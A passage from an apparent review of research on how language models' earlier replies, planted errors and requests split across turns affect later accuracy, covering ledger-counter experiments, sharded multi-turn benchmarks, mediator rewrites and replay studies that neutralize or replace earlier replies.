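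Copying of this sort falls between an inherited error and self-conditioning. If the model takes the earlier solution as given and restates it, it has processed a wrong value correctly, as it would by adding 6 to a wrong total of 47. But the user asked for the answer to the problem, so failing to solve it is arguably a new mistake. Copying can't explain the results of Sinha and colleagues, however. In the running sum, the total at turn 100 depends on a word that has only just arrived. Repeating an old total would almost always be wrong, so the wrong totals there must come from a failed update.

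### A counter that stays ten too high

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, planted an error in a task so easy that the model rarely makes new mistakes. The model, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off, keeps a ledger. Each message contains a short code, two numbers to add and a random string to copy. The model replies with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum and the string. If the code has appeared before, the model has to report a duplicate instead. All of the model's replies stay in the context.

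The model never miscounted the records in 20 runs of 400 steps each, or in a repeat of the same length on a second machine. The running sum failed far sooner, but it requires a lookup and an addition with two-digit numbers on every turn, while the counter only goes up by one. Serval calls the counter trivial and draws no conclusion from its stability alone, since the model may just be continuing a pattern. Among other sizes of Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model miscounted in 14 of 20 runs, the 14-billion model in none, and the 32-billion model in two.

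Shortly after step 100, Serval planted an error by changing the counter in the model's latest reply to 10 more than the true value. It left everything else alone and let the run continue to step 200. In all 20 runs, the model's counts 16 to 20 steps later were still exactly 10 too high.

The constant gap shows that this is an inherited error rather than self-conditioning. However, under the in-context inference account, a single error planted after 100 correct replies should have little effect.

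It would be harsh to fault the model for carrying the error forward, because detecting it would have required counting more than 100 records without writing anything down. Serval also points out that the task requires the model to carry the previous value forward.

In a parallel set of runs, a line before each message after the planted error gave the last valid count, which came from the experimenter's own program. All 20 runs returned to the true count, typically within one step and always within two. The model could use a correct value when given one, but these runs give no evidence that it could have found the value by itself.

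Counter errors also arose without planting when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message. The counter then failed in all 20 runs on both machines, although the block had little visible effect on the adding and copying. On one machine, the first miscount came after about 140 steps on average, and about 97% of the counts from that point on were wrong, which made 63% of all the counts wrong. Most of these errors probably came from one slip per run, after which the model counted on correctly from the wrong number, but a graph of wrong answers over time would make it look as if the model was steadily getting worse at counting.

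Serval used the irrelevant text to make a harder test of the reminder, in runs of 200 steps. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 of 20 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, and in none when a reminder of the true count came before every message. In another 15 runs, the model received a single reminder just after its first miscount. Four of these runs then stayed correct to the end, and four recovered but later went wrong again. In five, the model continued from its own wrong number and never returned to the true count.

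Those five runs are limited but striking evidence that models treat their earlier statements as premises. The context contained two conflicting counts, one explicitly labeled as valid, and the model continued from its own.

The ledger also shows how inherited errors can hide other mistakes. Serval at first used a scoring program that gave each line only one label and gave counter errors priority over errors in the code or the sum. Once the counter was off, the program labeled every later line a "counter" error. On one machine, this hid 22 of the 44 other errors that the model made alongside the irrelevant text. A study of self-conditioning that scored whole replies as right or wrong would have the same problem, because a new mistake in a reply that was already wrong would not change its score.

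Spotting duplicates was the one part of the ledger that got clearly worse over time. The error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% after that. Earlier mistakes might have caused this, so Serval looked only at steps before the first error in each run, which amounts to a naturally healed history. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors are too few to prove much, but they suggest that most of the rise had another cause. The model had more and more codes to tell apart, and it increasingly reported new codes as old ones. On the first machine, it did so once in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it.

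### From planted errors to real ones

Planted errors may differ from a model's own. A real slip in a running sum shifts every later total by the same amount. If an experimenter changes individual replies and leaves the rest correct, the totals jump away from the right value and back. A model reading that history has no reliable total to add to, and it might fail on turn 100 because the totals in the history are inconsistent. Sinha and colleagues describe their planted histories by error rate and format, but don't say whether planted errors carried over into later totals. They also didn't classify the models' new wrong totals by type of error, so we can't tell whether the models imitated the planted errors or lost track of the sum.

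It is also unclear whether artificial errors understate or overstate the harm done by a model's own mistakes. Nam and colleagues expect a model's own mistakes to do more harm than random ones, because the model already finds them plausible. They used both kinds, but on different tasks and different models, so their data can't show which does more harm. The planted solution that Lin and colleagues used could overstate the harm. It was off by 1, came with a claim that the model had checked it, and appeared just before the user asked for the answer, all of which made it unusually persuasive.

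The number of planted errors also matters. A model that is right 99% of the time will have about one mistake in its last 100 replies. For such a model, the relevant effect is that of going from no errors to one or two, and we can infer little about it from a steep fall in accuracy at an error rate of 50%. The single planted offset in the ledger is the most realistic amount of error in any of these experiments, and it caused no visible new miscounts. But increasing a counter by one is a very easy task, and a single error could have a different effect in a harder one.

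All the tasks with right answers are also artificial in that no tool reports an error and no user objects. If a coding agent wrongly concludes that it has fixed a bug, it will often run the tests, and the failures may work much like the reminder in the ledger. But an agent also has many more possible actions and more ways to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They add that their findings describe current models and are not inherent to the transformer design.

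These results are hard to apply today mainly because the models tested were small or outdated. Serval and Lin and colleagues relied mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters. Nam and colleagues measured the effect of repeated mistakes in detail only on models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The newest model in any of these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is no longer current. Of the three commercial models, it was the least affected by wrong answers in geometry but the most affected by planted opinions, so a single result can't show how strongly even this one model is influenced by its own words.

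A more convincing experiment would start from a model's own mistakes. Researchers would let a current model work until it makes one, then copy the conversation and correct the mistake and everything that follows from it in the copy. They would continue both versions many times and sort the later errors into inherited values, repeated answers and new mistakes. If the two versions differed only in inherited values, correcting the stored total would be enough, but if they also differed in new mistakes, the faulty replies themselves would have to be removed.

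## Simulated conversations in which the request arrives in pieces

Many mistakes in real conversations begin as guesses. A user leaves out a detail, and the model guesses it, like the model that added a bank fee to a running total before anyone had mentioned fees. By the time the user supplies the detail, the guess is already part of the assistant history. Experiments with planted errors can't show how often this happens, because the experimenter chooses the errors.

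In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models a request in pieces, which let the models make their own guesses. A revised version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), won a best paper award at ICLR, according to Microsoft's accompanying code release, *Lost in Conversation* (2026). Other researchers have since used the same method to extend and dispute the results.

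### A word problem in five messages

The method starts from benchmark problems written as complete instructions. One of them, from a collection of school math problems called GSM8K, is about a boy named Jay who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. It asks how long he needs to reach 60. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues split this problem into five messages, which they call shards. Slightly reworded, they are:

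1. When will Jay be ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. Jay needs 60 altogether.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

A model that responds after the fourth message will probably answer three hours, which is correct based on the first four messages, but the fifth message makes that answer wrong.

A language model proposed how to split each instruction and reworded the pieces so that each made sense on its own. The researchers discarded instructions that yielded fewer than three pieces. They then gave a model all the pieces at once, in order and shuffled, and discarded any instruction on which it scored below 80% of its score on the original wording. After checking and editing the rest by hand, they had 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools,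 solving math problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about 20 documents with citations.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It receives all the shards and the conversation so far, picks the shard that best fits the tested model's last reply, and rewords it casually. It reveals at most one shard per turn, and the tested model isn't told that the request is incomplete. Whenever the tested model offers an answer, software extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out, and the best answer's score counts for the whole conversation. A model can therefore have up to five tries at the snowball problem, but only one when it gets the whole problem at once. The researchers read several hundred conversations and found that errors by the simulated user or the scoring software disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

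For comparison, each model also attempted every task in a single turn, in two versions. FULL is the original instruction, and CONCAT is one message that lists all the shards as bullet points. If splitting had lost information, or rewording had made the problems harder, CONCAT scores would be low too. They averaged 95.1% of the FULL scores, and the smallest models accounted for much of the shortfall. The 80% filter guaranteed part of this agreement, but the control is still valid because its purpose is to make sure the shards contain everything a model needs.

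SHARDED, the setting with one shard per turn, differs from CONCAT in two ways. The user's facts arrive in several messages, and the model's own replies come between them. Comparing the two settings rules out lost information as the cause of the worse results in SHARDED, but it doesn't show which of these differences is responsible.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Repeated runs can distinguish a task a model can't do from one it does only some of the time. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They then averaged both measures over all instructions.

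Take an example from the paper, with ten pass/fail instructions. In a single turn, a model solves nine of them every time and never solves the tenth. Its average score is 90, its aptitude is 90 and its unreliability is 0. In split conversations, its average drops to 60, which could happen in quite different ways:

| Results in split conversations | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
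| Solves six instructions every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Solves nine instructions in 6 or 7 runs out of ten, and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

These measures are rather coarse for the pass/fail tasks, which are four of the six. With ten runs, an instruction gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 whether the model solves it twice or eight times. A model's success rate can therefore fall a long way before its aptitude changes.

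Aptitude fell by about 15% on average from FULL to SHARDED, and unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED conversations, the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores for the same instruction were about 50 points apart. Models could usually still complete a task on some tries, but much less consistently. More capable models were also more consistent in a single turn, but that advantage largely disappeared when the request was split across turns.

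### What the 39% drop averages

Every model did worse on every task when the request arrived in pieces. The results for GPT-4.1 are fairly typical:

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Drop from FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
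| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The paper's headline drop of 39% is an average of percentages like those in the last column, taken over tasks and then over models, so a task with low scores counts as much as one with high scores. For example, GPT-4.1 lost half its score on summaries, but that was only 13 points. Laban and colleagues also describe a fall from 90 to 65, which is 25 points, or 28%. The 90 and 65 can't be averages over all six tasks, because no model averaged more than about 78 even with the full instruction. They seem to describe the tasks that models do well in a single turn.

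GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable when a request was split across just two messages. In a smaller experiment, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each and regrouped the shards into one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 32, 45 and 56. The researchers conclude that it matters little how finely a user splits a request, although GPT-4o's rise from 49 to 71 suggests otherwise. They also point out that these instructions were more complex than most of the others, which had three to five shards, so models might handle simpler requests more reliably over two turns.

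Long-context degradation probably explains little of this. All the tasks needed fewer than 20,000 tokens of context, and all except the summaries typically fit within 8,000.

### Newer models

In February 2026, Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Part of the improvement may come from a change in baseline. According to The Decoder, the 33% compares SHARDED with CONCAT, while the 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. Against CONCAT, the original models' drop would have been roughly 36%.

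Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 of the same problems to test more recent models, leaving out captions and summaries. Averaged over eight models, accuracy fell from 91.7% with the original instruction to 55.4% with the request in pieces. These are the results for four of the newest models, in percent:

| Model | Python functions | Database queries | Tool calls | Math |
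|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 | 95 → 77 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 | 97 → 73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 | 98 → 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 | 95 → 65 |

The loss on Python has nearly disappeared for three of the four, but the other losses are as large as before. Stricter scoring accounts for some of the remaining loss, since Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer, while Laban and colleagues gave credit for the best one.

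Five of the eight models each solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database problems, which is odd because they come from four developers and differ greatly in size. If the models were failing because they relied on their own earlier guesses, we would expect their scores to vary more, so something about the problems or the scoring may be limiting all of them. Chen and colleagues can't rule this out because they used the original instructions as their single-turn baseline and had no equivalent of CONCAT.

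### Do models build on their early answers?

Laban and colleagues think that models commit to an answer too soon and then rely on it. Their evidence from the conversation records is all correlational, because they didn't change a model's earlier replies while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

In the Python and math tasks, the only ones where the timing of the first answer varied much, models scored higher the later they first attempted an answer. Conversations with a first attempt in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, and the average rose steadily to 64.4 for those with a first attempt in the last fifth. An early wrong answer that misleads the model later would produce this pattern.

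But the researchers didn't control when the models answered. A model may answer later when a problem is obviously incomplete and earlier when it looks simpler than it is, in which case the type of problem could explain both the timing and the score. The stopping rule may also distort the comparison. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so a successful first attempt always falls on the last turn. If the researchers measured progress by the turns that took place, such an attempt would count as late even if it came after only two of five shards.

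Answers also grew longer with each attempt. By the end of a split conversation, they were 20 to 300% longer than single-turn answers, depending on the task. Laban and colleagues call this answer bloat and attribute it to old assumptions that the model never removes. Another possible reason is that only harder requests lead to a sixth or seventh attempt, and these may need longer answers anyway.

Comparing only fully correct answers is more convincing. Correct Python programs averaged 850 characters in split conversations, 27% longer than the 668 with the full instruction. Correct database queries were 14% longer. Models probably solve mainly the easier problems in split conversations, which should make the correct programs there shorter. The extra code therefore looks like leftovers from earlier attempts.

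In the best-controlled analysis, Laban and colleagues sorted each model's ten runs on each instruction by average reply length. The fifth with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. Shorter replies went with better scores on every task except tool calls. Problem difficulty can't explain this, because the analysis compares runs of the same model on the same instruction. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. Models could also write more because a conversation is already going badly.

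The last sign has less to do with earlier answers. In the summary task, the user provides new documents each turn and the model updates its summary. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to documents from the eighth turn, 13% to documents from the first, and 8% each to documents from the second and third. An even split would give each turn about 12%. A model that mostly copied its previous summary would favor older documents over the newest ones. The pattern looks more like the known tendency of models to overlook material in the middle of a long text.

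### Is the simulated user to blame?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame poor communication between the user and the model. The simulated user is passive. If the model says that Jay needs three hours, the user doesn't object and just adds in the next message that some snowballs melt. A model may take this as a sign that its earlier assumptions were fine. Liu and colleagues also argue that guessing is a rational strategy, because training rewards models for being helpful and often penalizes evasive replies.

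They express the argument as a formula:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation), summed over all possible intents

The first factor is the ability to carry out a clear request, which they argue stays about the same however long the conversation gets. They attribute errors to the second factor, working out what the user wants. They also argue that larger or better-trained models can't solve the problem because the necessary information is missing from the conversation. That can't be right for these tests, because the user has revealed every shard by the end of a conversation that runs its full length, and models that get the same shards in a CONCAT list do nearly as well as with the original instruction. The near-perfect Python scores of some newer models also count against their argument.

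To fix the misunderstanding, Liu and colleagues put another model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice for the assistant to answer. To prepare the mediator, a further model derives rewriting rules by comparing failed conversations with the matching single-turn instructions. This step used five problems per task, which the researchers then left out of the test. They ran the four pass/fail tasks five times each, with the shards in a logical order so that a confusing order couldn't cause errors.

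| Model | Full instruction | Request in pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(GPT-5.2's four scores for the full instruction actually average 91.1, not 92.7.)

The mediator thus recovered a little over half the loss. Other ways of reusing the conversation helped GPT-4o-mini much less. A summary raised its score from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, which stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that models retain the facts but don't correctly infer how the user wants them applied.

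However, the mediator also removes the assistant's earlier replies from what the assistant reads. Under one of the generated rules, the mediator must collect details that only the user provided and ignore the AI's responses. If models do badly because they rely on their own earlier answers, removing those answers should also help, so the mediator's success doesn't show which explanation is right.

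The mediator also leaves a gap of 13 to 20 points that Liu and colleagues don't explain, and CONCAT, a much cruder rewrite that lists the shards in one message, seems to work better. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the same four tasks, and it scored 84.4 with CONCAT. Its score with the full instruction was almost the same in both studies. The comparison isn't exact, because CONCAT uses the original shards and not the simulated user's casual versions. But if the user's fragments were simply hard to interpret, listing them in one message shouldn't help this much.

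The two explanations overlap, because a message can seem to confirm an earlier guess only if the model has made one. A user who objected to wrong guesses might well prevent some of the errors. Laban and colleagues rarely saw their simulated user do this, but they still expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because real users may misunderstand the model, give up, or never supply all the information.

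### Requests that change

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates users who also change their minds. It treats a benchmark problem as what the user ultimately wants and builds the earlier conversation backward from it. The user can reveal a new detail, revise an old one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding one. The last message always completes the original problem, so the benchmark's own answer still works for scoring.

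They tested nine models on math, database queries, searching for information and repairing software. GPT-5.5's scores, in percent, were:

| Changes during the conversation | Math | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two new details | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
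| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The software column covers only 50 problems, so each problem accounts for two points. Three of the nine models scored zero on software repair with all six changes. Tack and colleagues attribute results like these to agents using up their allowed tool calls, mostly on looking through files.

In tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT-5.5 lost only 3 points on math when the user added two new details, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points on problems from the same collection in tests by Chen and colleagues. The tests used different models, but their simulated users also behaved differently. Tack and colleagues' user announces each new detail with a phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention," and does so only twice. Chen and colleagues instruct their user to be lazy and provide as little as possible, and it often has more pieces to deliver. The contrast gives some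 support to Liu and colleagues, since the size of the loss seems to depend partly on how the user talks.

Switching tasks was the most harmful change in math and database queries. After a switch, the model's earlier replies may be correct answers to a different request, like the UMAP code whose settings ended up in a t-SNE program. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current request at the end of each turn in math conversations. Its statements were 98% accurate in conversations with two new details, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches, so misreading the request probably explains many of the errors after a switch.

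It may not explain all of the errors. When the researchers restated the correct current request on every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below its single-message score of 80%. The extra errors would have occurred even though the correct request was in the context. That gap is only five problems out of 100, though.

Chen and colleagues also studied suggestions that the user withdraws. In one of their problems, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. Partway through the conversation, the user suggests two bags instead. The answer becomes $150 if the user confirms the change and stays $300 if the user withdraws it. The eight models averaged 55.4% accuracy without a suggestion, 49.9% after a confirmed one and 47.4% after a withdrawn one. About 60% of the new errors after a withdrawal contained the withdrawn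 detail, although the automatic check also counted mentions in explanations and code comments.

The withdrawn detail came from the user, so this result differs from cases of models relying on their own earlier replies. Chen and colleagues also put the complete problem, the suggestion and its withdrawal into one message. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, compared with 8.1 points in conversation. The model hadn't written anything before this message, so its own output can't have caused the 7.5-point drop. An outdated value in the context can evidently reduce accuracy, whoever put it there.

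In another of their tests, the user asked two neutral questions, such as how the number of bags enters the calculation. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points, although the questions neither added nor changed any requirements. Each question prompts the model to write more about a problem that is often still incomplete, so the model's replies could have more influence here. In four models that Chen and colleagues tested further, four pairs of such questions lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and four withdrawn suggestions lowered it by 20.8 points. The neutral questions may have lowered accuracy because of the extra replies, the longer text or the distraction.

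### Questions that require a search

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the method to systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. They split 750 questions that require facts from several documents into pieces and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models and seven search methods. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 11.7% on average, or 5.1 points out of 100. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

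In this setting, the rewording itself lowered scores. Averaged over the seven search methods, scores fell 5.8 points from FULL to CONCAT and rose 0.6 from CONCAT to SHARDED. BM25, which matches keywords, lost the most from the rewording, at 11.7 points. It regained 5.2 of those points when the shards arrived one at a time, because each turn brought another search. Without any search, scores fell 2.5 points from the rewording and another 1.5 from the separate turns.

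Repeated searching can mask the drop in score caused by splitting a question across turns, so Handa and Azad also compared only cases in which the system had found all the supporting documents in both settings. The split conversations still scored 11.6 points lower than the full questions. One possible reason is that the model receives the conversation so far and the documents found for the current turn, but not the documents from earlier turns. As after compaction, all that remains of an earlier document is what the model wrote about it. Here, the model wrote that text before it had received the whole question.

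## Replayed conversations with the model's replies removed

Models do worse when a request arrives in pieces, but simulated conversations alone can't show whether the models' own earlier replies are the cause. To help find out, an experimenter can replay a finished conversation, keeping every user message unchanged, deleting or changing the model's earlier replies, and having the model answer the last message again. A consistent difference between the old and new answers must come from those earlier replies, either their content or the length they add.

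A replay can't show how the model's replies affected the user. A different early reply might have led the user to write a different next message, but the replay keeps the original message, even if in it the user complains about a list that has been removed.

### Real conversations with shorter histories

Huang and colleagues replayed a few hundred real conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and ShareLM, which combines logs from several sources. They chose conversations by mathematical and technical keywords, but the sample also included finance, education and creative writing. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models (Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B). From the second turn on, each model answered each user message once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared each reduced-history answer with the full-history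 one on quality and staying on topic, and picked a winner or declared a tie.

| What the model saw besides the current message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| All user messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the previous message and the reply to it | Often about as good |
| All user messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Somewhat lower quality, about equally on topic |
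| Nothing | Much worse |

Keeping full replies in the history often led a model to repeat earlier material. In one conversation about splitting text into segments, the user's fourth message asked for a new function. With the full history, the model wrote 21,174 characters, reused its code from the first turn, and never produced the function. With summaries of its replies, it wrote 5,065 characters and produced the function. Summaries shortened the median answer by about 25% across the four models. Because summaries keep the model's conclusions, including wrong ones, their success is stronger evidence of harm from long replies than from mistaken ones.

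The history mattered so little partly because many messages didn't depend on it. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the user messages as self-contained requests, 30.5% as follow-ups with concrete feedback ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1% as follow-ups without concrete feedback ("Reflect on your response"). Removing earlier replies can't do much damage to the answers to self-contained requests, so these requests pull the overall result toward a tie.

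The replies were more useful on follow-ups. Qwen3-4B's answers without them won roughly 40% of these comparisons and GPT-5.2's roughly 30%, and the rest were losses or ties. Those are still high win rates for answers written without the replies the user was responding to, but many follow-ups contained enough detail to answer from scratch. For example, one user who wanted a revised plan for a storage server listed the new priorities in order, and the first message had already specified the disks.

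### How far to trust the judge

One of the researchers checked 60 of GPT-5's judgments by hand and agreed with 54 on quality and 55 on staying on topic. That is reassuring but doesn't settle whether to show the judge the earlier replies. The judge had them in the main comparison, which might make it favor answers that match them. When the judge had only the user's messages, answers written without the replies did about as well as answers written with them, and sometimes better. But if a user writes that the second reference is wrong, a judge without the earlier replies can't check whether the model fixed the right one.

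The "Reflect on your response" message came from a conversation about Python functions. When its earlier reply was in the context, Qwen3-4B repeated its tutorial instead of reflecting on it, and the judge gave it 3 out of 10. When that reply was removed, the model had nothing to reflect on, but it wrote a plausible reflection and scored 7.

In the placeholder condition, the model also received a note explaining the placeholders and telling it to focus only on the user's most recent message. That note alone could keep answers on topic.

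### Replies written by other models

In the main experiment, the replies in the history came from the logs, so the models were mostly reading another model's words presented as their own. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each model's own replies. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B had done better when the logged replies were kept, but they did better when their own replies were removed.

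These results don't establish that models are more easily misled by their own words than by others'. The logged replies from WildChat came from GPT-4 models, and a model with 8 billion parameters probably writes worse replies, which could do more harm regardless of who wrote them.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, includes a similar comparison. The tested models continued from their own history, a history generated by GPT-5.5, or the GPT-5.5 history with the assistant's replies emptied. In one type of conversation, models usually did better with either GPT-5.5 version than with their own history, which suggests that outdated information in their own replies hurt them. In another type, the GPT-5.5 history helped only when its replies were included. Those replies seem to have reminded models of conditions, such as safety requirements, that were easy to overlook in the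 user's messages.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, hallucinations and stylistic habits that spread from a model's earlier replies into later ones. To estimate how common it is, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge at each turn of a conversation whether an earlier reply had harmed the current one. Haiku had no second version of the reply to compare, so this method can only count turns that look polluted.

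The replays provide better evidence for individual cases. In the t-SNE example, the judge gave 3 out of 10 to the code with the leftover UMAP setting and 8 to the code that GPT-5.2 wrote with its earlier reply removed.

In another conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote code for a chart in an Android app and invented the import lines, which tell a program where to find a library's code. The user objected and pasted in a correct example. The model agreed and corrected the function names but kept the invented imports. It wrote the correct imports when its earlier reply was removed from the context. The user's correction hadn't mentioned the imports, and the model seems to have treated everything the user didn't mention as correct.

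The researchers picked these examples from cases where the answer was much better without the model's earlier replies, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, since a model can give a better answer on a second try with nothing changed.

Answers to math problems can be checked without a judge. Huang and colleagues used 103 GSM8K problems that Laban and colleagues had split across turns, and found that keeping the model's earlier replies could lower accuracy. In one problem, John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree. He can use 80% of it, each 4-foot log gives five planks, and each plank sells for $1.20, so he gets 16 logs and sells 80 planks for $96. When Qwen3-4B knew only the tree's height, it assumed the tree was a cylinder 10 inches across and calculated a volume of 44.2 cubic feet. It used that number through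 the next four turns and answered $97.80. With its earlier replies removed, it answered $96.

The invented diameter, which Huang and colleagues blame for the wrong answer, cancels out when the model divides the usable volume by the volume of one log. Most of the extra $1.80 comes from the model miscalculating the volume of that cylinder, which should be 43.6 cubic feet. The final answer is therefore wrong mainly because an earlier error carried over, much like the running total that stays 2 too high. The unnecessary assumption did harm by adding a calculation that could go wrong.

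GPT-5.2 made a different kind of mistake in a problem about tea at a party, where its earlier answer was correct for the information given so far. With 10 quarts left over and four students who drank 1.5 quarts each, it answered that there had been 16 quarts, or 4 gallons. The user then added that 16 students drank 2 quarts each, which raised the total to 48 quarts, or 12 gallons. The model left out the first four students and answered 10.5 gallons, but it answered 12 when its earlier replies were removed. Its complete earlier answer may have made the new message look like a correction instead of an addition, which would fit the argument by Liu and colleagues that models misread what users intend.

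### Neutralizing replies in 2,973 split conversations

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, applied the replay method to all six tasks from Laban and colleagues and scored the results automatically from 0 to 1. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. After each split conversation, they replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last one again. They call this neutralization.

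Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577, a gain of .027. That small average hides large effects in both directions:

| Conversations | Change in score after neutralization | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +.027 | +.013 to +.041 |
| Tool calls | +.223 | +.181 to +.265 |
| Database queries | +.036 | −.007 to +.080 |
| Python functions | −.133 | −.180 to −.087 |
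| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −.149 | −.186 to −.111 |

The averages give each model and each task equal weight, so we can recalculate them with one left out. The average change is about −.012 without the tool-call task and about +.071 without DeepSeek. The overall result is therefore positive only because of the tool-call task, and DeepSeek lowers it.

Li and colleagues don't explain why tool calls gained so much. Each request in the task collection they used needs several calls. A model that made two of the calls in earlier replies may give only the third in its last reply, and the scoring software would count that as a failure. If this is what happened, the models failed because they treated the earlier calls as already executed, fairly reasonably, and not because they relied on a wrong statement.

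The loss on Python is easier to understand, because an earlier reply often contains most of a working program. Without it, the model has to write the whole program again in one reply of at most 1,000 tokens. The t-SNE and Android examples also involve code, so keeping earlier replies in a coding conversation can preserve either a bug or a correct program.

DeepSeek's result may reflect the effect of the placeholder as much as the effect of its own replies. Several turns of "Acknowledged" form a pattern, and a model that continues the pattern will acknowledge the last message instead of solving the problem. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Judging by their description of the method, they also didn't give their models a note explaining the placeholders, whereas Huang and colleagues did.

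On the four pass/fail tasks, neutralization turned 303 of 595 failures (51%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) into failures. Neutralizing every conversation raised the overall success rate from 69% to 75%.

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The researchers set the models to pick the most likely token every time, but results still varied between runs. They took 60 replays in which changing a single reply had made a large difference and ran each one twice more. Only 43 changed in the same direction all three times. But random variation should improve about as many conversations as it worsens, so it can't easily explain the net gain of 108.

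### Is it just that the history got shorter?

"Acknowledged" is much shorter than a typical reply, so the gain could come from reducing long-context degradation. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until the placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. On 264 conversations, short placeholders raised the average score by .069 and length-matched ones by .068.

So the shorter context doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least in conversations of this length. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two kinds of placeholder is fairly wide, from −.039 to +.035, and an effect of .03 would be as large as the whole average gain in the full set. The researchers also matched length in words, not tokens. A model can probably ignore one word repeated 200 times more easily than 200 words of varied text about the problem, so the control accounts for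 length but not distraction.

The gain in this sample was more than twice the +.027 gain for all conversations. The sample excludes conversations with no earlier reply to replace, which may account for part of the difference, and its small size may account for the rest.

### Replacing one reply at a time

Neutralizing the whole history can't show which reply mattered. To find out, Li and colleagues used a method they call Turn Surgery. They took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced one earlier reply, and replayed the user's remaining messages, with the model writing a new reply to each. They then restored the original reply and did the same with the next one.

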